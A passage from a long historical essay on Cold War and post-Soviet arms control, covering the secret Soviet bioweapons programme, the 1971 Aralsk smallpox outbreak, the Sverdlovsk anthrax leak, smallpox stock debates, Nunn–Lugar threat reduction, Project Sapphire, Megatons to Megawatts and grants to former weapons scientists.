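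Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation with about 40 facilities. By the late 1980s the whole weapons programme, including the army's own institutes, employed some 60,000 people. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in the Siberian town of Koltsovo, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons, and the rest were told that it was civilian or defensive.

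Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. Soviet officials who visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 complained that the tour was superficial, and the KGB told weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false stories of a secret programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest these stories may have caused a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. The evidence for this is thin. According to CISSM, none of the available Politburo papers mentions the stories, and no former insider had heard of them.

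Nixon's renunciation was close to what ChinaTalk calls demonstrated cooperation, but it did not lead the Soviet Union to show restraint. Some Soviet officials doubted the renunciation, while others apparently saw a chance to gain an advantage undetected.

### The outbreak at Aralsk

In August 1971 a young fisheries scientist came home ill to Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, after nearly four weeks on a research ship in the Aral Sea. Local doctors did not recognise smallpox until late September, by which time it had spread to her brother and others. Ten people caught it, and the three who had never been vaccinated died. Officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in under two weeks and stopped almost all transport in and out of the city.

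The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the WHO, as international rules required, even though a Soviet doctor was working in the organisation's smallpox unit. The outbreak remained largely unknown abroad until a Kazakh scientist gave American researchers the secret medical report. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes a translation of the report.

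The Soviet report suggested that the scientist had caught smallpox ashore at one of the ship's stops, or that the virus had come overland from Afghanistan. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician whose analysis appears with the translation, thought the dates made infection at a port unlikely. Smallpox symptoms usually begin 11 to 15 days after infection, but the report said she fell ill on 6 August, only eight days after the first listed stop. She told Zelicoff in 2002 that she had never gone ashore and had fallen ill on about 11 August. That would place her infection near 30 July, when the ship was probably downwind of Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet army tested biological weapons in the open air.

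General Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician, had already told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test on the island infected a technician on a passing ship. He said he had telephoned Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered silence.

A weapons test is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, as Rigdon and Fricker say. It depends on one woman's memory after 31 years and on Burgasov, who wrongly claimed that everyone she infected had died. The evidence for Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain could partly resist the vaccine is much weaker. Three of 25 vaccinated contacts of one patient fell ill, compared with one of 48 in a study in Pakistan, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Zilinskas's 2016 paper adds to the confusion by dating the accident to 1972 and reporting five deaths.

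Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence noticed the outbreak. From the 1950s to the 1970s, American intelligence had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological programme.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. Tucker and Zilinskas put the deaths at 85 or more. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Burgasov defended that explanation in Geneva and the United States as late as 1988. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that they were harming the convention and destroying détente.

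*The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) argues that such secrecy also delays diagnosis, because it misleads doctors about the hazard they face. In 1979 international commissions were finishing their inspections of countries formerly infected with smallpox, but no foreign scientist had a right to visit Sverdlovsk. Russia's openness about laboratory accidents is still in dispute. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reported that the WHO and the United States were pressing Moscow for more information after a worker died at a Siberian anti-plague institute in 2026.

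Inspections might have made a difference, since the prospect of them under a different treaty had more visible effect on the Soviet stockpiles than eleven years of the biological convention. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its biological stockpiles because a chemical weapons treaty, then under negotiation, was likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. However, the army and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued.

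### The defectors, and a world without vaccination

The West learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. American intelligence apparently first heard of Soviet work on smallpox weapons from his debriefing. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat who now calls himself Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992.

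Alibek told the CIA that the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox and stockpiled several tons of it. He was senior enough to know, but he is the main source for the quantity. In his summary of the book, Leitenberg rejects Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile to deliver biological weapons. Alibek had not mentioned the missile in his debriefings, and American intelligence did not believe it existed. Leitenberg also concludes that the stockpiles never included genetically modified germs, though some were ready by 1990. It is still not known what the army intended to do with any of these weapons.

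Eradication made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon. During the campaign, an attacker would have faced many vaccinated people and doctors who knew the disease. Most countries stopped routine vaccination after 1980, and the United States had stopped in the early 1970s. Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* explains that people vaccinated once in childhood probably keep only partial protection, so the vulnerable share of the population grows every year. Governments cannot easily restart universal vaccination, because the standard vaccine occasionally kills and few people would accept that risk for a disease nobody catches.

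Eradication created an incentive to cheat, because each country that stopped vaccinating made the virus more valuable to any government that secretly kept it as a weapon. The WHO's commissions could confirm that people had stopped catching smallpox, but they had no authority to search military freezers.

### Three governments and a closed door

Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government privately in May 1990. When Alibek brought the official denial to the Foreign Ministry, a deputy minister told him that "none of what is written here is true". Mikhail Gorbachev also told Western leaders that the weapons did not exist. Britain and the United States did not want to weaken him while he was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and cutting nuclear arms, so they kept the matter quiet.

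In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had described. The two sides had first negotiated the length of each visit, the size of the team and what its members could record, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories.

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the offensive programme. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and promised access to military sites. Russians were to inspect British and American facilities in return.

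Western teams visited non-military sites and confirmed what their governments had suspected. But from late 1993, Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and rules before anyone entered a military site. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Reciprocity had made the visits politically acceptable to Russia, but it also let its negotiators keep delaying further visits. The Western teams never entered the army's institutes, and by 1996 Yeltsin was refusing to discuss the matter with President Bill Clinton.

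CISSM blames the Russian Defence Ministry and arms industry, which overruled concessions by Russia's diplomats. It also concludes that Yeltsin was either never serious or wholly incompetent. He had promised to dismiss the generals responsible but never did. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes a more mixed verdict from David Kelly, a British specialist who took part in the visits. He considered producing evidence of Soviet violations a significant achievement, but thought the agreement had "failed dramatically" because Russia would not account for its programme.

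The visits showed that inspectors could learn a good deal about biological sites, at least when a defector helped choose them, but also that a determined host could hide a lot. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a permanent inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". CISSM draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Soviet case, that without verification a state can cheat on a major treaty for 18 years. Mahley was right that inspections would miss things, but the alternative was no inspections at all, and the Soviet programme had flourished under those conditions.

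### The last two stocks

Seventy-four laboratories reported in 1975 that they held samples of the smallpox virus. In 1978 a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, killed one person. In 1980 the WHO asked countries to destroy their samples or hand them over, but it had no power to check that they did. By 1983 the only authorised stocks were at the CDC in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow, the two laboratories that had tested samples during the eradication campaign.

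Poor security at the Moscow institute became a worry after the Soviet collapse. In 1994 the Russian government moved the institute's smallpox stock to Vector without first asking the WHO. According to Alibek, Vector had helped turn smallpox into a weapon. It was later among the former weapons institutes that received Western aid.

WHO advisers wanted the remaining smallpox virus destroyed by the end of 1993, and the World Health Assembly later set a date of June 1999, but the virus was not destroyed by either date. In 2002, after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the assembly allowed research on the live virus to continue indefinitely. At a stormy WHO meeting in 2011, Dawn reported, the United States and Russia both resisted other countries' demands to destroy it.

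Supporters of keeping the virus argue that scientists may need it to develop drugs and better vaccines, and that undeclared stocks are the greater danger. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory. Opponents reply that accidents and theft could still happen at the official sites. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that a 2010 review for the WHO found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

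The argument was still unresolved in August 2026, when Asher described it, and both stocks remained. WHO inspectors who visited Atlanta that spring found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). Destroying the stocks would also give less assurance than it once would have. No inspector could prove that nobody had removed a sample beforehand, and Tucker expected that skilled laboratories would soon be able to recreate the virus from its published genetic sequence. The best remaining argument for destruction is that governments could then treat any possession of the virus as a crime.

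### Was eradication still worth it?

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* estimates that ending it cost about as much as a dozen miles of highway. The Soviet deception does little to weaken the case for eradication. At the 1967 death rate, ten more years of smallpox would have killed at least 15 million people, and only an enormous deliberate release would outweigh that. Abandoning the campaign would probably not have stopped the weapons work either, since the Soviet army was already working on smallpox in the 1960s, when most countries still vaccinated.

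The deception undermines the use of smallpox as evidence that rivals become more trustworthy by working together. The Aralsk outbreak came in the fifth year of the intensified eradication campaign. Zhdanov promoted both eradication and the weapons programme, and years of contact between American and Soviet doctors did not reveal the weapons. The contact may even have reassured outsiders too much. In the 1990s, *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, published in The Scientist, described Russia as no longer a military threat and its civilian researchers as sharing the values of scientists elsewhere. Many surely did, but Biopreparat had also officially been a civilian organisation.

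The Soviet weapons programme does not imply that the United States should have made cooperation on smallpox conditional on Soviet restraint in weapons. If American officials had discovered the programme in 1971 and forced the Soviet Union out of the eradication campaign, the campaign would have lost its largest vaccine donor while smallpox was still spreading in South Asia, and the Soviet army would have kept its virus.

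## 1991 to 2012: Nunn–Lugar and the securing of Soviet nuclear weapons

The Russian army let the United States pay to destroy Russian nuclear missiles in the same years that it kept Western inspectors out of its biological institutes. The money came through Cooperative Threat Reduction, better known as Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who proposed it in 1991. The programme is the clearest historical case of one power paying to close a gap in a former enemy's defences.

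### Four nuclear states in place of one

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year. It had some 30,000 nuclear warheads and enough material for 60,000 more, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. More than 11,000 of the warheads were on long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan now all had nuclear weapons on their soil, at hundreds of sites.

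Americans feared that a republic's leaders or a rogue commander might seize some of these weapons. They also feared that guards and scientists who were no longer being paid might sell what they guarded or knew. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Soviet collapse left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work.

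Fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb requires, was in some ways a greater worry than finished weapons. A thief could carry it in small amounts, and the Soviet Union never had a comprehensive system for counting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* explains that the Soviet authorities had relied on guards and remote locations to keep outsiders away, and on the Communist state's control over its own people to prevent theft by insiders. By 1992 that control was gone, and a site without a reliable inventory could lose material without anyone noticing.

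Some Russians think the West exaggerated the danger. Vladimir Orlov, who founded the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, says in its *Interview With Vladimir Orlov About The Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) that nobody ever stole enough weapons-grade material to build a bomb and that Russia generally coped well. But he also recalls "grave problems" with security and "literally no money" between 1992 and 1994, and thinks coping would have been much harder without American help.

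### Getting the law through Congress

Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In autumn 1991 he and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan when they saw that Congress would not vote for what looked like foreign aid. Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, in drafting a smaller proposal limited to weapons.

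Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, briefed senators on the danger over breakfast. Senator Joe Biden argued that by helping to secure the Soviet weapons, Americans would be "assisting ourselves". The Senate passed the proposal in November by 86 votes to 8, and the House accepted it.

The law let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its other accounts to help destroy, move, store and safeguard Soviet weapons. Before spending any of it, the president had to certify that the recipients were committed to reducing their arsenals, and early versions of the law also required certifications on arms control compliance and weapons modernization. Officials had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing money to a project. The money came out of the defence budget, so aid to Russia competed with spending on American forces.

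In January 1992, according to the Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, Carter proposed that the programme tag and secure the weapons, move them to perhaps 25 sites, dismantle them, store the material and clean up. Progress was slow. President George H. W. Bush's officials thought the programme premature and spent less than $30 million in its first year. After three years the government had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, and its authority to spend another $329 million had expired.

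### How a project worked

Much of the delay came from legal agreements that later proved very important. The United States first needed a treaty-level umbrella agreement with each country to set the rules for every project there. The agreement gave American staff legal immunities, exempted equipment from taxes and customs duties, and protected the US government and its contractors from liability. Russia signed in June 1992 and Belarus that October, but Ukraine and Kazakhstan did not sign until late 1993.

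The two governments then negotiated an implementing agreement for a particular kind of work, such as dismantling missiles. It set how much the United States would spend and what each side had to do. The Pentagon could hire contractors, usually American firms, only after this agreement was in place. The two governments amended it as Congress provided more money.

The United States gave the recipient governments goods and services instead of cash. At first the Pentagon sent cranes, cutting tools and vehicles. Later it hired companies to do more of the work, and from 2001 five large American contractors ran most of the projects, using subcontractors. Giving aid in this form limited the opportunities for theft, but it was slow because the Pentagon put the early contracts through its ordinary purchasing procedures.

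American officials also had to check what became of the equipment. In 1994 GAO found that they had not carried out any audits, and Congress demanded a full account. By 1995 audits had begun in Russia and Ukraine. Access to sites remained the hardest part, because an official checking whether Russian soldiers were using a fence properly might also learn where Russia kept its warheads.

Russia's own bureaucracy also slowed the work. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, contrasts it with Ukraine's in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015). In Ukraine one deputy defence minister handled customs, access, contractors and money for the entire nuclear arsenal, while in Russia several ministries shared responsibility for the same projects, each with its own rules. A proposal to put one body in charge of each project failed because no ministry wanted to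 lose a source of funds.

### What the programme destroyed

By 2012 the programme had dealt with large numbers of Soviet weapons, according to American officials. The table compares what the Soviet Union had deployed in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service, with what the programme had dealt with about 20 years later. The figures for missiles and bombers destroyed are official American ones that Dvorkin cites.

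| | Deployed in 1991 | Eliminated with American help |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on long-range forces | more than 11,000 | more than 7,500 (deactivated) |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | nearly 1,400 | 902 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 940 | 684 |
| Heavy bombers | 162 | 155 |

Russia kept dozens of heavy bombers, although subtracting one column from the other gives seven. The figures presumably differ because the programme scrapped some aircraft that were already out of service. It also helped destroy 498 missile silos, 33 submarines and 906 nuclear air-to-surface missiles, and close more than 190 nuclear test tunnels.

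A warhead counted as "deactivated" once technicians had taken it off its missile, even if nobody destroyed it. Russia insisted on dismantling its own warheads, and critics complained that the programme had not led to the verified dismantlement of a single one. Clinton's officials replied that this had never been the programme's purpose. Russia could not fire a warhead at the United States without a missile, but removing the missile did not make the warhead less useful to a thief. The most impressive numbers therefore mainly measure how far the programme reduced the danger from Russia itself, rather than the risk of theft.

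Congress authorized a total of $8.79 billion for the Pentagon's Nunn–Lugar programme between 1991 and 2012. Dvorkin gives the same figure for what Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus received, which is almost certainly too high because the programme also funded projects in other countries. The Russian Foreign Ministry put Russia's share at about $5 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near*. With related work by the Energy and State Departments, the American total exceeded $13 billion.

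The programme's greatest political success, the removal of nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, may have cost it very little. The three countries promised in 1992 to give up the weapons but then hesitated, partly because of the cost of destroying missiles and silos. After Clinton's officials promised to help pay, all three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons and sent the warheads to Russia. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and the other two countries in 1996. American armoured blankets, containers and improved railway wagons made the journeys safer.

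GAO concluded in 1995 that the aid delivered so far had had limited material impact, and other critics observed that these countries had agreed to disarm before much money arrived. Both points are correct, but a promise of aid can change a government's decision before any money is spent. Ukraine also obtained reactor fuel and security assurances, so aid was not the only inducement. American aid probably removed one of the main reasons the three governments had for delaying.

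### Project Sapphire

One operation in Kazakhstan dealt directly with the danger of theft. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, outside the town of Ust-Kamenogorsk, held about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium left over from Soviet times. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that this was enough for roughly 20 bombs.

Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, was the first American official to learn of the uranium. He inspected it in March 1994 with Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and then pressed his government to act, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Tests showed that the uranium was about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* cites Kazakh accounts that give more of the credit to Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev,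 and in which he initiated the project with Russia's full knowledge.

American officials first considered leaving the uranium where it was and guarding it better. They decided against this because the plant needed expensive improvements that Kazakhstan could not afford to maintain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* reports that the officials would also never have been sure the uranium was safe. Oak Ridge already stored far more uranium, so the shipment would add little to its burden.

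Thirty-one Americans arrived in secret in early October. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists 25 technicians from an Energy Department contractor, a communications specialist, a doctor and four members of the agency that carried out arms control inspections. They spent nearly a month packing 581 kg of uranium into 448 foam-filled barrels. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that the factory also held unshipped crates, addressed to Tehran, of beryllium, a metal used in some nuclear warheads.

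At three in the morning in November, trucks carrying the uranium set off for the airport and began sliding on the icy roads. Weber told Kassenova, in *Project Sapphire* (2022), that he dreaded having to tell Washington that a truck had gone into the Irtysh River. Bad weather had also delayed the American cargo planes, which left for Delaware between 18 and 21 November, depending on the account. Unmarked, heavily armed trucks then took the uranium to Oak Ridge, where the government planned to dilute it into reactor fuel, as PBS reported.

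Sapphire is the best evidence that the fears of 1991 had some basis. A large amount of bomb material was sitting in a plant that its new owner could not afford to protect, and the crates suggest that Iran had at least done business there. Sapphire is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals, because Kazakhstan was not an American rival and had no use for the uranium, and Russia had only to avoid interfering. Removing material is also simpler than guarding it, because after the planes left, nobody had to negotiate access to Ulba or maintain its fences to protect that uranium.

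### Bomb uranium for power stations

Russia had too much uranium to fly out in barrels and would not have given it away, so in February 1993 Russia and the United States agreed on a sale. Over 20 years, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons stocks and sell it as fuel for American nuclear power stations. The amount was equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013). People soon called the deal Megatons to Megawatts.

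Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, compared with about 90% in a bomb. Russian plants therefore mixed each tonne of weapons uranium with enough less enriched uranium to make about 28 tonnes of fuel. Nobody could use this fuel in a bomb without enriching it again.

The buyer was USEC, an American company that the US government owned until 1998. According to TASS's *Final batch of nuclear fuel under Russia-US program sent to US processing*, USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work that the fuel represented and returned as much natural uranium as making the fuel from scratch would have required.

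The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013, on schedule. *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2013) reports that the company bought more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel for $8 billion. *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013), drawing on the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, says that Russia earned $17 billion. The value of the returned natural uranium probably explains much of the difference. The fuel generated nearly a tenth of American electricity for 15 years, according to an Energy Department statement in the Los Alamos Daily Post.

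This deal disposed of more bomb material than anything else the two countries did together, and it lasted through quarrels that disrupted other projects. The obvious reason is that both sides made money from it. Russia could pay its nuclear workers when it was nearly bankrupt, and American power companies got fuel they would have had to buy anyway. Each side also monitored the other, and transparency measures covered American plants until the last of the uranium had left them (Thomas 2013, a presentation from the US nuclear security agency). The method is hard to copy, however, because few dangerous materials have a commercial use this large.

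### Fences, detectors and inventories

Much of Russia's remaining fissile material stayed in laboratories and factories, where the only option was to protect it better. From 1994 the US Energy Department let its weapons laboratories work directly with their Russian counterparts, which became known as lab-to-lab cooperation. Siegfried Hecker, who judged the Russian nuclear complex so favourably, was then director of Los Alamos and helped start it.

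The joint teams put up fences, stronger doors and alarms to delay intruders. They installed portal monitors at the exits to detect radiation from material that a worker might be carrying out. They also set up accounting systems, in which staff measured the material, labelled and sealed its containers, and kept computer records of every movement. The monitors and accounting systems were meant to counter theft by employees, against which fences were of little use. Such theft had become more likely than a break-in now that the KGB no longer watched everyone.

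Congress gave the work $70 million in 1996, when the Energy Department took over its budget from the Pentagon, and $145 million in 2000. George W. Bush's administration planned to cut the budget in 2001, but after the September 11 attacks Congress restored it to about $179 million and added another $120 million.

The Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy was reluctant to let Americans into its most sensitive sites, and some officials demanded equal access to American ones. According to a summary published by the National Academies, GAO found progress in 2007 but was uncertain whether Russia would maintain the equipment. GAO also wanted the Energy Department to change how it counted the buildings it had secured, which suggests some caution about the official totals.

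Nobody can say how many thefts these measures prevented, but the teams did enable sites to account for material they had previously been unable to account for. That supports Hecker's claim that cooperation helped, but not the stronger claim that someone would have stolen enough material for a bomb without it.

### Locked gates and unused equipment

The Russian military was even more secretive about its warheads. The Pentagon bought 123 km of fencing for warhead storage sites, and the Russian Defence Ministry said it would put the fence up itself but made little progress. The Pentagon also bought alarms and other equipment for the sites' interiors, but could not install them because no American was allowed inside. One agreement on moving and protecting warheads took more than 18 months to sign. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), the Russian government did not want to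 reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close.

New agreements in February 2003 gave the Americans some access. Two years later Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up the work, and by the end of 2008 the Americans had finished their improvements to the warhead sites. The equipment and the danger had hardly changed since the 1990s, so the delay had come from secrecy rather than technical difficulty.

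The Pentagon spent about $335 million on a fortified storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for material from dismantled warheads. GAO had warned in 1994 that no agreement allowed Americans to check what went into it. There was still no such agreement when the building was ready in December 2003, and Russia began filling it in July 2006. The material was probably safer there than in most other places, but American officials could not confirm that it came from weapons.

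The worst waste of money involved heptyl, a toxic liquid rocket fuel. In 1993 Russia asked for help disposing of the heptyl from its scrapped missiles, saying its tanks were full. Russian officials also told the Americans that Russia's space programme could not use the fuel. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk. In January 2002, when the plant was almost ready for testing, the Russian space agency revealed that nearly all the heptyl had gone to commercial rockets. The implementing agreement did not require Russia to deliver any fuel or to let Americans inspect the tanks.

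A second project failed a year later, when the regional government refused permission to use land at Votkinsk for a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors. The Pentagon had spent almost $100 million designing the plant, although local residents had protested from the start. Again, the agreement had not made Russia responsible for obtaining the permit.

After these failures the Pentagon began to put each side's obligations in writing and to stop work if the other side did not meet them. In 2004 it halted new construction at a chemical weapons destruction plant for three months, until Russian officials dropped their demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house. GAO thought management had improved but said no procedure could remove the risk of depending on another government.

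The two failed plants account for about 4% of the roughly $5 billion that Congress had authorized by 2005, a tolerable record for work inside a former enemy's weapons complex. The share of waste may be higher, because GAO also found that the Pentagon had completed 77 projects without formally evaluating any.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

The most persistent objection in Congress, a concern about relative gains, was that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. "If we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money," said Representative Gerald Solomon.

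Whether the aid freed Russian money for building missiles depends on what Russia would have done without it. If Russia would have paid to scrap a submarine and the United States paid instead, Russia kept the money, even though the aid came as equipment and services. Supporters answered that Russia could not divert such aid to building missiles, but their better argument was that without American help Russia would have left its old weapons where they were and modernized anyway.

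Some evidence supports the critics on missiles. Russia began making the cuts required by START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, before much aid arrived. Clinton's officials did not dispute that Russia could probably have complied without help, but said that aid made the process faster and safer. Dvorkin rejects Russian claims that the programme was a trick to disarm the country, arguing that it destroyed only missiles nearing the end of their extended service lives. His argument also supports the American critics, because Russia would have had to retire those missiles before long. But Russia had so little money in the early 1990s that it might simply have let them decay.

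The critics have a much weaker case against aid for fences, detectors and inventories. Russian officials gave these a lower priority than the Americans did, so the aid probably replaced little Russian spending.

The Cato Institute charged that the aid had freed resources for the war in Chechnya. The dates and amounts make this hard to believe. When the war began in December 1994, the United States had spent only about $120 million across all the recipient countries. Cato also complained that the programme had so far done very little, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it helped finance a war. By May 2003, spending in Russia had reached only $1.7 billion, or roughly $160 million a year. If freed money was the danger, Megatons to Megawatts should have caused more alarm, since it paid Russia cash that its government could spend on anything.

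The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Budget for Defense* raised a related worry about a centre in Moscow that gave research grants to former weapons scientists. GAO had found that some of them still worked part-time on weapons. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' pay so that they would not sell their skills abroad, and had never required them to leave their institutes. That is a reasonable defence if the main fear is that the scientists will help Iran build a bomb, but not if it is that they will help Russia improve its own.

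Congress responded by narrowing the programme without ending it. During the 1990s it banned spending on officers' housing, environmental clean-up and the conversion of arms factories, which all looked like general aid to Russia. The housing ban made it harder to close missile bases, because some former Soviet republics could not legally discharge officers until they had housed them.

Russian officials also worried about relative gains. Some complained that Americans were learning secrets at military sites, and as Russia's economy recovered, they increasingly disliked being treated as aid recipients. In 2012 a Foreign Ministry source quoted by TASS called the agreement "discriminatory", and that October Russia announced that it would not renew it in its existing form.

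## 1992 to 2026: aid to former bioweapons laboratories

The United States spent far less on the remains of the Soviet biological weapons programme than on missiles and plutonium. By 2003, according to GAO, it had provided $6.4 billion for all threat reduction in the former Soviet Union. Between 1994 and 1999, only about $20 million went to research projects for former bioweapons scientists. This small aid effort is still the closest precedent for cooperation against bioterrorism, because it dealt with living germs and people who knew how to turn them into weapons.

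### Scientists on $40 a month

About 50 institutes from the Soviet programme survived, most of them in Russia. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) cites an estimate that up to 5,000 senior weapons scientists and another 10,000 people had skills that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The budget of the bacteriology institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Many senior scientists told GAO's auditors they earned $40 to $80 a month.

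Some former Soviet bioweapons scientists looked for other employers. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts this and adds that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists emigrated and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons. American officials told GAO that from 1997 Iran and other countries tried harder to obtain expertise and materials from at least 15 institutes.

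The germs were also poorly protected. Vector held more than 15,000 strains of virus, including smallpox, Ebola and Marburg, and Obolensk kept 2,000 microorganisms, including genetically engineered anthrax. A thief could carry out dried anthrax spores in a thumbnail-sized vial that an X-ray machine would not reveal. American teams had installed radiation monitors at Russian nuclear sites, but there was no equivalent device for detecting germs.

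Much of the equipment could serve either medicine or weapons. Vector had two large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, a critical step in making a biological weapon. Pentagon officials believed nobody had used them in years. Another institute, at Serpukhov, had ten smaller chambers and was using them for toxicology.

### Research grants

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow in November 1992 to give former weapons scientists civilian work. An institute that wanted American money first had to promise not to do offensive research or help hostile states or terrorists. American agencies then reviewed each proposal for scientific merit and possible military uses. The ISTC paid the scientists directly, tax-free, so that their institutes could not divert the money, and its managers checked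 progress every quarter. A foreign scientist worked with each team but usually met them only about once a year.

Biology was a small part of the ISTC's work. From 1994 to 1999 the United States gave $8.5 million through it to 61 biotechnology projects on subjects such as vaccines and pollution cleanup. By 2001 Congress had provided $227 million for the ISTC and a similar centre in Ukraine, covering all weapons fields, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001).

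The US Energy Department spent another $11.7 million on 53 projects that were supposed to lead to commercial products, but none had by 2000. In 1999, GAO found that only 37% of that programme's money had reached the former Soviet institutes, while American national laboratories kept 51% and the rest supported American companies. Congress later limited the laboratories' share to 35%.

Altogether the grants reached more than 2,200 people, including about 745 of an estimated 5,000 senior weapons scientists (15%). If the Energy Department's biological projects followed the 37% pattern, about $12.8 million reached the institutes, or roughly $5,800 per person. That was six years' pay for a scientist earning $80 a month, although some of the money must have gone to equipment.

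In 2000 American officials planned to spend about $220 million over the next five years. Half would fund the continuing civilian research, and $40 million would improve safety and security. Vector and Obolensk would each get fences, sensors and cameras costing $1 million to $1.5 million. Another $36 million would pay for joint research on dangerous germs, including work at Vector on diagnosing and treating smallpox. The Americans expected to learn from this research, because several Pentagon officials thought the Russians were at least 20 years ahead in understanding biological weapons.

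Even the larger budget was small compared with what the United States spent on biological defence at home, which was $1.4 billion in 1999 alone. A few years later, the Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* criticised the United States for spending more than $14 billion on preparing for an attack without quickly securing known collections of germs abroad. Barrett had predicted this neglect of prevention.

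### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

American officials said they had evidence that the grants had discouraged at least 15 institutes from working with countries such as Iran, but the evidence was classified. Officials at three of the six institutes GAO visited said they had turned down suspicious proposals because of their promise to the Americans. This may have been true, but the institutes' funding depended on their saying so.

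Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, puts the figure at 21% and names the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Among scientists with Western grants, 12% would consider moving there, compared with 25% of those without.

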